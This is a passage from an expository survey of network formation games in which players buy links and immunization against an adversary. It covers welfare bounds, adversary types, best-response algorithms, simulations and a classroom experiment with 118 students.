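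An attack may lower welfare only slightly. Suppose the thousand players form a star, immunization costs 3, and only the hub buys it. The adversary kills one spoke, and the other 999 players stay connected. Their total benefit is 999², and welfare is 996,000. Goyal and colleagues asked how much lower welfare can be in an equilibrium than in such networks. The worked figures in this section are original calculations, many based on the published formulas.

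### Equilibria that waste almost everything

The empty network is an equilibrium whenever a link costs at least 1. If nobody is immunized, the adversary kills one player, the others get 1 each, and welfare is n − 1. With a thousand players, welfare in the star is about 997 times as high. This ratio grows with the number of players, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit. In the model of Cerdeiro and colleagues, the price of anarchy is bounded because a designer chooses the links and can rule out the empty network.

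Welfare can also stay very low when players link but don't immunize, as in the separate stars of three from the previous section. With 333 such stars and a link price of 1, welfare is 2,322. Immunization would have to cost more than 661 to deter a hub from immunizing herself and linking to all the other stars, and this threshold rises with the number of players. At fixed prices, such networks therefore stop being Nash equilibria in large populations, although they can still be swapstable.

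Goyal and colleagues exclude these cases by considering only non-trivial equilibria, which have at least one link and at least one immunized player. They also assume that C_E is above 1 and that neither price grows with n. The last assumption matters because players can waste much of the possible welfare on protection. In a star of a thousand immunized players, for example, nobody can safely stop paying, so they would keep paying even at 400 each, which uses up 40% of the possible welfare.

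### Why an attack rarely splits the network

Goyal and colleagues prove that every non-trivial equilibrium has welfare of at least n² − O(n^(5/3)) against the maximum carnage and random attack adversaries. Spending is easy to bound because an equilibrium has at most 2n − 4 links and n immunized players, so the players spend at most (2n − 4)C_E + nC_I, which grows linearly in n. It is harder to show that the survivors stay connected.

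The network is connected before the attack. Suppose one component contains an immunized player and a link, and another player is outside it. Whoever paid for the link gains more than C_E from belonging to the component. An outsider could typically gain at least as much, for the same price, by linking to an immunized member. The new link doesn't create a larger vulnerable region, so it doesn't attract the attack. The proof needs several further cases for outsiders who are already targets.

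The adversary's targets are single players. If a target region had two or more members, one of them would have paid for a link inside it. She could replace that link with one to an immunized player next to the region. She would then stay connected to the rest of the network and no longer die whenever the attack hit her former neighbours.

**An attack is unlikely to cut off many players.** A cut vertex is a player whose removal disconnects the network. Cut vertices hold together parts called blocks, each of which stays connected after the loss of any one member. In the flower from the previous section, the centre is a cut vertex and each petal is a block. The block-cut tree has one point for every block and one for every cut vertex, with each cut vertex joined to the blocks she belongs to. It shows which players an attack on each cut vertex would separate.

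Goyal and colleagues call a targeted cut vertex heavy if her death would leave no component with at least (1 − ε)n players, where ε = 2√C_E / n^(1/3). With a thousand players and a link price of 2, ε is 0.28, so the death of a heavy player leaves fewer than 718 players in the largest component. The proof limits the total probability of such an attack by showing what players would otherwise do:

- If there is only one heavy player, she can immunize herself. She would then reach at least 717 players after any other attack, so at a price of 3 she stays vulnerable only if her chance of being the target is at most 0.4%.
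- If several heavy players lie on one route, an immunized player at one end can link to an immunized player at the other end. She then keeps at least 281 more players whenever the adversary hits the route, so a link price of 2 deters her only if this happens less than 1% of the time.
- If heavy players lie on several branches of the tree, a new link may protect its buyer only against attacks on one branch. Each branch can then be too safe to justify a link, even though the branches together carry more risk. The proof allows for a total risk of n^(−1/3), which is 10% with a thousand players.

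Most attacks therefore leave at least (1 − ε)n players connected. But the proof has to assume that each of these attacks separates a share ε of the players. This assumption alone lowers the welfare it can guarantee by about 2εn², which grows in proportion to n^(5/3).

### Why the first bound was weaker than it looked

Doubez and colleagues point out that the result seems to leave little to improve because of how the model counts benefits. A player gets 1 for everyone she reaches, so the welfare of any well-connected network includes an n² term, which is much larger than n^(5/3) when n is large. If she instead lost 1 for everyone she could not reach, her incentives would be the same, but the n² term would disappear, leaving only the costs of links, immunization and lost connections.

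Measured this way, a star of a thousand players costs 4,000, which is 1,000,000 minus its welfare of 996,000. The star's cost grows in proportion to n, while the 2016 bound allows costs that grow as n^(5/3). The bound therefore doesn't rule out equilibria that cost a hundred times as much as the star, or ten thousand times as much in a large enough population. Kliemann's price of anarchy for an adversary who cuts one link is a stricter standard, because his players minimize costs.

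Doubez and colleagues prove that welfare is at least n² − O(n), the same form as without an attacker. They count how many vulnerable cut vertices can lie between two players, rather than classifying cut vertices as heavy or light.

Suppose the route between two immunized players crosses k vulnerable cut vertices. If any of these dies, each of the two players loses everyone on the other side, unless a direct link joins them. For each cut vertex that could die, the link would save the two players, between them, connections to all n players except the cut vertex herself and anyone her death cuts off from both. These excluded groups don't overlap, so together they contain at most n players. The adversary attacks each cut vertex with probability at least 1/n, so the link's combined value to the two players is at least k − 1. One of them must value it at (k − 1)/2 or more, and would buy it if (k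 − 1)/2 exceeded C_E, so in equilibrium k is at most 2C_E + 1.

If any players are vulnerable, there must also be many of them. Immunizing gains a vulnerable player at least n/2 times her probability of being attacked if she stays connected to at least half the network whenever she survives. With u vulnerable players, this probability is 1/u, so she stays vulnerable only if u is at least n/(2C_I).

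The bound follows from these two facts. With a thousand players, C_E = 2 and C_I = 3, a route crosses at most five vulnerable cut vertices, and the adversary hits any given player with probability at most 0.6%. An immunized player loses contact with someone only if the attack hits that person or one of the cut vertices between them, so the probability is at most 6 × 0.6% = 3.6%. On average she loses contact with at most 36 players. In general, the expected loss is at most 4C_I(C_E + 1), which doesn't depend on n.

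The formula of Doubez and colleagues allows for two more losses, so the total benefit is at least 962². Subtracting the highest possible spending leaves a guaranteed welfare of 918,452. The next table compares the two proofs at the same prices, with all figures as shares of n².

| Players | Star with an immunized hub | Guaranteed by the 2016 proof | Guaranteed by the 2025 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
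| 100 | 96% | 4% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 43% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 93% | 99.99% |

The guarantee still allows equilibria with about 20 times the cost of the star, but this factor no longer grows with the number of players. The guarantees are not very informative for groups of a hundred players or fewer, and real equilibria may be much better than either proof guarantees.

### An adversary who aims at welfare

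For the maximum disruption adversary, Goyal and colleagues could extend their bound only to equilibria that are connected before the attack. They left open whether every non-trivial Nash equilibrium is connected. They also found that swapstable equilibria can be disconnected under this adversary, with welfare that is only a fixed multiple of n.

The earlier proof relies on being able to add a link between two immunized players without changing the attack. This is possible against maximum carnage and random attack, but any new link can change a maximum disruption adversary's target. In the 25-player example from the previous section, a link to a group of seven is worth nearly 9 to the player who buys it, even though all seven die as a result. The link is worth this much because it diverts the attack from a cut vertex the buyer depends on. Doubez and colleagues therefore had to identify when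 a link can't be worth more than the number of players it leads to.

Their solution covers a wider class of adversaries, which they call super-quadratic disruptors. Like the adversaries in the previous section, they minimize the sum of f(x) over the surviving components, but f must meet two conditions:

- **f is strictly convex.** Each additional member of a component adds more to f than the previous one did. The adversary then prefers to kill a cut vertex rather than someone at the edge of the same component.
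- **f(x)/x² never falls as x grows.** This makes large components especially attractive targets. If an attack leaves no fragment with more than half of a component's players, it destroys at least half of that component's value to the adversary.

Maximum disruption, with f(x) = x², just meets the second condition, and f(x) = x³ meets it easily. The function f(x) = x^1.5 is strictly convex but does not meet the second condition, because splitting a component into equal halves would destroy only 29% of its value. Maximum carnage, with f(x) = x, meets neither condition, so it needs a separate proof.

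If both prices are above 1, large non-trivial equilibria against any super-quadratic disruptor are connected. A disconnected equilibrium without isolated players can have at most C_E + C_I + 2 components, because with more, a player in the smallest one could gain by immunizing and linking to all the others. The components must also be small, because a well-placed player in the second-largest could immunize and link to the largest, raising her benefit by at least half the largest component's size. After dealing with isolated players and some other cases, Doubez and colleagues conclude that a disconnected equilibrium has at most (C_E + C_I + 2)(2C_I + 3C_E) players. If C_E = 2 and C_I = 3, the limit is 84 players.

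In a connected equilibrium, the adversary never attacks a cut vertex. Suppose he did, and consider the smallest fragment that any of his possible attacks would split off. A player who had paid for a link inside this fragment could move it to an immunized player on the other side of the cut vertex. The adversary might then attack somewhere else in her fragment, but she would still be connected to everyone outside it. She gains from the move because, before it, every possible attack separated her from at least as many players as her fragment contains.

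The attack therefore kills one player and leaves the other n − 1 connected. With a thousand players at the same prices, welfare is at least 991,009, or 99% of n². This exceeds the 92% guaranteed under maximum carnage, even though the disruption adversary chooses the most harmful target in any network. His choice of target gives players whose loss would split the network a stronger reason to immunize themselves, as in the tree of 15 players from the previous section.

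### An attacker who does more damage

If players respond to the adversary's rule when they build the network, then the rule that does the most damage to a finished network need not lead to the worst outcome. Doubez and colleagues demonstrate this with an attacker designed for the purpose. He also minimizes the sum of f(x), but with an irregular f:

| Component size | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Any other size |
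|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Links and immunization cost 6 each. Nine players form a connected group, with an immunized player at the centre and four arms of two vulnerable players each. In each arm, the outer player pays for a link to the inner one, who pays for a link to the centre. Everyone else is isolated and vulnerable.

Killing an isolated player lowers the sum by 2, while destroying an arm shrinks the group from nine to seven and lowers the sum by only 1. The attacker therefore targets a randomly chosen isolated player. The nine connected players are safe, and each isolated player survives with probability close to 1.

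An isolated player who links to the centre would reach ten people at a cost of 6, but she would also enlarge the group to ten and raise f to 7. Killing her would return f to 4, lowering the sum by 3, whereas destroying an arm or killing another isolated player would lower it by only 2. She would therefore be the only target and would certainly die. She could join safely by also immunizing herself, but this would cost 12 in total for a benefit of 10. Isolated players therefore stay isolated, and the network is a non-trivial Nash equilibrium.

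Its welfare is n + 17. With a thousand players this is 1,017, compared with at least 991,009 under a super-quadratic disruptor at the lower prices used above. The attack itself does almost no harm, since it kills one isolated player. Welfare is low because the threat of attack deters other players from joining the group. A maximum disruption adversary facing the same network would attack the group of nine, and the links of the players in its arms would no longer be worth their price.

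The result shows only that a low-welfare equilibrium exists against this attacker. With a thousand players at the same prices, the star with an immunized hub is also an equilibrium. Since f is 0 for all large components, the attacker is indifferent among the spokes and kills one at random. A spoke who dropped her link would become his only target, so she keeps it. Welfare in this star is 992,001, and the players end up with one thousandth of that only if they fail to coordinate on the star.

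The attacker is also artificial, since he values a component of eight more than one of nine and places no value on components of 11 or more. Doubez and colleagues leave open which properties of f lead to low welfare. For a defender, the example suggests that a threat against newcomers could do more harm than the attack itself.

### When an attack may fail to spread

In *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread*, the adversary picks a player at random, and the attack crosses each link independently with probability p, so it no longer always kills everyone it could reach. Players cannot buy immunization.

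Large connected networks can survive without protection if attacks don't always spread. Suppose n = 1,000 players form a star, each spoke pays 2 for her link, and an attack spreads across a link with probability p = 0.1. An attack on a spoke then reaches the hub only 10% of the time and otherwise leaves 999 players connected, whereas an attack that always spread would kill everyone. The expected total benefit is about 90% of n². The star is an equilibrium because a link between two spokes would add a connection only when the hub dies.

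Uncertain spread also makes it harder to bound the number of links. The bound of 2n − 4 relies on players knowing exactly which of them will die together, so that they can recognize a redundant link. When spread is uncertain, a player may want several routes because she doesn't know which will survive. The new bound is O(n log n / p), which for a fixed p grows slightly faster than the number of players.

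The proof starts from a network with more links than this and repeatedly splits it wherever only a few links join two parts. At most n − 1 such splits are possible, and they can't remove all the links, so some group must remain in which every possible split would cut at least a fixed multiple of (log n)/p links. In such a group, the links that transmit the attack almost certainly connect everyone, so an attack that reaches one member almost always kills them all. A link on a cycle inside the group is then worthless to its buyer. If the attack reaches the group, she almost certainly dies, and if it doesn't, the rest of the cycle still connects her. She would drop the link, so the network was not an equilibrium.

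The known equilibria have only a fixed multiple of n links, so the true limit may be lower by a factor of log n. If p is below 1/n by a fixed factor, the number of links is at most n times the larger of 24,000 and 1/C_E. This bound is too loose to matter for most networks, since even a complete network has fewer than 24,000n links until there are about 48,000 players.

For the welfare result, an equilibrium counts as non-trivial if it has at least one link. If the population is large enough, the largest component of any such equilibrium contains at least a third of all players. To see why, suppose a thousand players formed four components of 250. A player who linked to another component would gain 250 contacts if the attack started in one of the two remaining components, which happens half the time. She would lose at most 250 if it started in the component she had joined, which happens a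 quarter of the time. Her expected gain is at least 62.5 contacts, so she would add the link at any ordinary linking cost. With three equal components, this calculation no longer guarantees a gain, which is why the theorem guarantees only a third.

A large component could still break apart after the attack. If the equilibrium has at most a fixed multiple of n/p links, welfare is at least a fixed share of n². This guarantee is much weaker than n² − O(n), because the share may be well below 1. It also doesn't cover equilibria with more links, up to the limit of O(n log n / p). In a denser network, an attack is more likely to reach almost everyone.

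Exact payoffs are also very hard to calculate in this model. In principle, a player has to consider every combination of links that might transmit the attack, and a network with 40 links has more than a trillion of them. Computing the expected payoffs is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult logic puzzle. No known method can compute them exactly for every network without the time required becoming unmanageable as networks grow. Checking whether a given network is an equilibrium is just as hard. The theorems don't require exact payoffs because they show only that some player could gain from a particular change. Players could estimate their payoffs by simulating many attacks, but they might miss small gains that would rule out an equilibrium.

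## Whether players can find these equilibria

The welfare results predict behaviour only if players can reach an equilibrium, which is hard because each player has so many options. In Goyal and colleagues' game with 50 players, each player can choose from more than a quadrillion combinations of links and immunization.

### Computing a best response

In most network formation games where players want a central position, finding a best response to the others' choices is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. Friedrich and colleagues found a fast method for this game, against both the maximum carnage and the random attack adversary. It uses the fact that most combinations of links include some that can't benefit the player.

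The algorithm first erases the player's own links and immunization. It then finds the components the network would have without her, which are of two kinds.

An attack either destroys a component without immunized players completely or leaves it whole, so a second link to it is never worth buying. The player only has to decide which of these components to join. If she stays vulnerable under maximum carnage, she and the components she joins must not form a region larger than every other. Her decision is therefore a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Here the limit is the size of the largest vulnerable region. The algorithm finds her best choice if she must stay below the limit, where she is safe, and her best choice if she may also reach it, where she shares the risk of attack with other regions. If she immunizes herself, there is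 no limit, and she links to every component whose size, multiplied by its probability of survival, exceeds the price of a link.

Suppose a game has 19 players, one without links and the rest in four vulnerable groups of 7, 5, 4 and 2. A link costs 2 and immunization costs 3. The player without links can choose from 524,288 combinations of links and immunization, but only a few are worth comparing.

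| Her choice | What the adversary does | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No links | Destroys the group of 7 | 1 |
| Joins the group of 5 | Destroys the group of 7 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Joins the groups of 4 and 2 | Destroys her region or the group of 7, each with probability 1/2 | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 |
| Immunizes and joins the groups of 5 and 4 | Destroys the group of 7 | 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 |

Her best response is to join the group of five and stay vulnerable.

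In a component with immunized players, the player needs to consider only links to immunized members. The algorithm groups players into blocks whose survivors stay connected to one another whichever target the adversary picks, so one link to a block is enough. The blocks are separated by vulnerable regions whose loss would split the component. The blocks and these regions form a tree, which Friedrich and colleagues call the Meta Tree.

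If the player buys two or more links into the component, she needs to consider only blocks at the ends of the tree. Suppose three blocks lie in a row, with one vulnerable player between each neighbouring pair. If she links to both end blocks, a single attack can remove only one of the vulnerable players, and she still reaches the middle block through the other. The algorithm therefore works inwards from the ends of the tree and checks at each stage whether one more link into a branch is worth its price. Separate branches don't affect one another, so it never has to compare all combinations of links.

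For example, suppose two immunized hubs have ten vulnerable spokes each, and one vulnerable player connects the hubs. A newcomer who stays vulnerable and links to one hub becomes one of 22 possible targets. A link to the second hub would help her only if the adversary killed the connecting player. It would then keep her connected to 11 players, the second hub and its ten spokes, so its expected benefit is 11/22 = 0.5.

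The last step compares the best plans with and without immunization. For n players, the running time grows at most in proportion to n⁵ under maximum carnage and n⁶ under random attack. Random attack takes longer to compute because each possible size of the player's region carries a different risk. The running time should usually be much shorter, since Friedrich and colleagues found at most about 100 blocks in random networks of 1,000 players and 2,000 links.

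Running the algorithm once for every player shows whether a network is a Nash equilibrium. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this makes the model's predictions more plausible, because players with limited computing power could end up in or near an equilibrium. But the algorithm requires every link and every immunization decision as input, and real players rarely have that information.

### When a link changes the target

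The maximum disruption adversary makes the problem harder because a new link can redirect the attack, so the player can't judge the parts of the network separately. Àlvarez and Messegué handle this by first assuming the result of the attack and then looking for links that fit it. They score each vulnerable region by the sum of the squared sizes of the components that would survive an attack on it, which is the quantity this adversary minimizes.

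The algorithm fixes a lowest score and the number of regions that tie for it. It then finds the best set of links that would produce exactly those two values, again by working through a tree of blocks, and repeats the search for other values. With n players, the score can't exceed n² and at most n regions can tie, so there are at most n³ cases to check, or 125,000 for 50 players.

The proof covers only networks that are connected before the player adds her links, although Àlvarez and Messegué believe their techniques can be adapted to disconnected networks. Doubez and colleagues cite the result without this condition. Their 25-player example has three components, so the proof does not cover it.

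### Simulated players who make one change at a time

Goyal and colleagues simulated players who search much less thoroughly. On her turn, a player considers only the small changes that define swapstable equilibrium, such as swapping one link for another. Among 50 players, someone who has bought two links has only 287 alternatives to compare. Players move in a fixed order, and a round ends when everyone has moved. The simulations start from random networks because players starting from an empty network would never leave it if each link cost 1 or more.

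The simulated players always settled on a swapstable equilibrium against the maximum carnage adversary. When links and immunization cost 2 each, the number of rounds they needed grew much more slowly than the number of players.

The outcome depended heavily on prices. In one set of simulations, Goyal and colleagues gave links and immunization the same price and ran ten simulations at each of three prices. Each simulation started with 50 players and about 125 links in total. The last column of the table gives an original calculation of the average payoff in a star whose hub is immunized. This star is an equilibrium at all three prices.

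| Price of each | What happened to the links | Who immunized | Average payoff in the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fell to about 49, forming trees or networks with perhaps one cycle | Some players, often in early rounds | 46 |
| 6 | Fell to zero in some runs; in others fell well below 49 and recovered | Some players in the runs that recovered | 42 |
| 10 | Fell to zero in every run | Nobody | 38 |

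In the empty network, the average payoff is 0.98. The star is still an equilibrium at a price of 10 and would have given the players almost forty times as much, but players who make one small change at a time don't find it.

The starting network probably explains much of this. Almost all players begin in one large vulnerable region, which the adversary is certain to destroy. A player who immunizes herself survives but has hardly anyone left to reach, so she does better by dropping a link. If immunization is cheap, it becomes worthwhile while the network still has enough links to rebuild from, but if it is expensive, the network may disappear first. In the runs where the network recovered at a price of 6, a few players eventually immunized, and others then bought links to them.

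This process also creates hubs. Goyal and colleagues ran 200 simulations with 100 players, a link price of 0.5 and an immunization price of 2. In each final network, they divided the best-connected player's number of links by the average number. The ratio ranged from 6 to 41, with a mean of 15.8. A star of 100 players, which is more centralized, has a ratio of 50. The best-connected player was immunized in all 200 runs, although on average only 23% of players were. Players who immunize early attract links because they offer a safe connection, and each new link gives them more reason to stay immunized.

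Friedrich and colleagues repeated the simulations with prices of 2, but let players choose full best responses. Play settled in about half as many rounds, and welfare in the equilibria with links and immunization was close to the best possible. One run began with 50 players, 25 links and no immunization. A player whom several others had already linked to immunized herself in the first round, and everyone who moved after her linked to her. Play reached an equilibrium after three more rounds.

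### Can the changes go on forever?

Goyal and colleagues conjectured that play by single changes generally converges, and quickly. They also constructed an exception in which even full best responses cycle forever. Twenty vulnerable players form five groups of four, immunization is too expensive to consider, and a link costs 7/6. In each group, player 1 buys a link to player 2, player 2 buys one to player 3, and player 3 buys one to player 4.

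The adversary destroys one of the five groups at random, so player 3 expects 4 × 4/5 − 7/6, or about 2.03. If she drops player 4, her group shrinks to three and is no longer a target, which raises her payoff to 3. Player 4 is now alone with a payoff of 1 and can get 2.03 by linking to any of the three. If she chooses player 1, the group is a chain again, but now player 3 is at the end and player 2 pays for the link to her. Player 2 therefore drops player 3, who rejoins at the other end, and so on.

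The cycle depends on how the excluded player breaks a tie. If player 4 linked back to player 3, who had just dropped her, nobody in the group would gain by changing anything. Goyal and colleagues therefore suspect that play converges if players move in random order and break ties at random.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted this version of the conjecture since. A common way to prove convergence is to find a quantity that rises with every improvement, so that play can never return to an earlier network. Goyal and colleagues could not see how to apply that method here. Friedrich and colleagues observed reliable convergence in simulations but did not prove it. The review of related work by Doubez and colleagues (2025) lists results on best responses and welfare in this game but none on convergence.

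### An experiment with 118 students

Goyal and colleagues also had 118 undergraduates play the game as part of a network science course at the University of Pennsylvania. The students received a detailed document and a lecture with worked examples, then had two days to think about strategy without discussing it with each other. A link cost 5, immunization cost 20, and the adversary was the maximum-carnage type. Each student's grade for the assignment equaled her payoff.

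The students met in a courtyard, where they could walk around and talk quietly to people next to them, but could not address the whole group. They could make non-binding promises. Each student used a sheet to record her links and whether she bought immunization. She could hand it in at any time but not change it afterwards. The session took about 30 minutes.

The students built a network around two large immunized hubs, each linked to many players who had bought only one link. The two hubs were linked directly and also through a chain of three vulnerable players. A third, smaller hub was connected to one of the large hubs through two other vulnerable players. The largest vulnerable regions were two groups of three, so six students each had a one-in-two chance of being killed.

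To measure how far the students' network was from equilibrium, Goyal and colleagues started their simulation from it. The simulation reached a Nash equilibrium after four rounds, in which 15 of the 118 players changed their choices. The number of players who changed is better evidence of closeness to equilibrium than the number of rounds, because the run described by Friedrich and colleagues also needed only four rounds from a random network. Most students had chosen well given what the others did. The changes mainly replaced risky chains with direct links between hubs, cut links between vulnerable spokes, and removed unnecessary immunization.

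The students' survey answers suggest that they reached this outcome by agreeing on a plan rather than adjusting to one another's moves. Many arrived with a scheme for the whole class. Some wanted a cycle, which would have required putting over a hundred people in order through quiet conversations. A star was much easier to organize because each student needed to know only the hub's number.

The hub had to accept a lower grade than the spokes. In a single star of 118 players, the hub would receive 117 − 20 = 97 and each spoke would expect 111. One of the two large hubs said she volunteered so that everyone else could score highly. The other expected the grades to be curved, and thought he would still do well compared with students left out of his network.

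Many students doubted that a hub would keep the promise to immunize. They had little reason to, because a hub with many vulnerable neighbours is certain to die without immunization. Instead of relying on this incentive, some trusted the first hub because she had marked her choice in pen, and others chose between the hubs by gender.

A student who had missed the plan created one of the two doomed groups by linking to three people, assuming that one of them would be immunized. The student later wrote, "If they die, it will be my fault." The student made this mistake because they didn't know what others had done, a problem that doesn't arise in the best-response algorithm.

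The experiment shows that people can coordinate on a good network in this game, but it was one session at one pair of prices. Goyal and colleagues chose those prices partly because their simulations usually produced well-connected networks there, whereas much higher prices usually led to empty or fragmented ones. The students had also studied networks, received training in the game and could talk to one another. The session doesn't test whether a class that can talk could agree on the star at a price where simulated players fail to find it.

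### Other laboratory evidence

The session in Pennsylvania appears to be the only published experiment in which people choose both links and protection against an attack. Other experiments cover only parts of the problem.

Several experiments give subjects a fixed network to defend. In *BASCPS* (2020), 145 students at Purdue University each divided 24 units of defence among the links of a network to protect a valuable asset. They played ten rounds on each network and learned after every round whether the attack had succeeded. On average, they moved more defence to the critical link as the rounds went on, which suggests that they had put too little there at first and learned from experience. *Morshed* (2020) uses an experiment of the same design and size to test for bias in how people allocate security spending. Its subjects received $5 for taking part, plus $7.50 for each network they successfully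 defended in a randomly chosen round.

*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) compares human and automated defenders over 40 rounds on a network with six points that an attacker can target. The 80 people who completed the experiment worked in software and IT services. In each round they chose one point, then saw which one the attacker had picked and what they had earned. Half also saw probabilities that an automated system had calculated for the links.

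Other experiments put subjects in the attacker's position. *Network Inference in Public Administration* (2024) describes one by McBride and Hewitt, in which subjects saw part of a fictional criminal network and chose whom to arrest. Their task was harder than that of the adversary in the theory, who sees the whole network before attacking.

Without attacks, people can be good at forming stable networks. Comola and Fafchamps (2015), in *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Link Formation with Competition*, recruited 48 groups of six students in Paris. Each student could hold at most two links, every link needed consent, and its value depended on the partner. Players took turns cutting links and making offers until a full round passed without a change, up to a limit of eight rounds.

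The groups reached a stable network in 86% of games. Stability here also meant that no pair would gain by dropping other partners to link with each other. Games went faster when players knew everyone's payoffs, but groups didn't need this information to reach a stable network. When groups failed, it was mostly because players rejected offers that would have made them better off. Some tried to be strategic where a simple choice would have been best, and others refused to link with someone who had turned them down earlier. Standard models leave out such grudges, since in these models a past refusal doesn't change what a link is worth.

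This game was easier than one with an attack, because a player's payoff depended only on her own links, and players who always chose the best immediate option were guaranteed to reach a stable network. In the game of Goyal and colleagues, a link between two players can decide whether a third dies.

Whether players reach a stable network also depends on the rules of play. Comola and Fafchamps cite work by Di Cagno and Sciubba in which players submitted all their link proposals at the same time and could not communicate. Indirect connections also affected payoffs in that work, and the players rarely converged on a stable network. Those rules are closer to the formal attack game, in which everyone chooses at once, than to the half hour of conversation in the courtyard.
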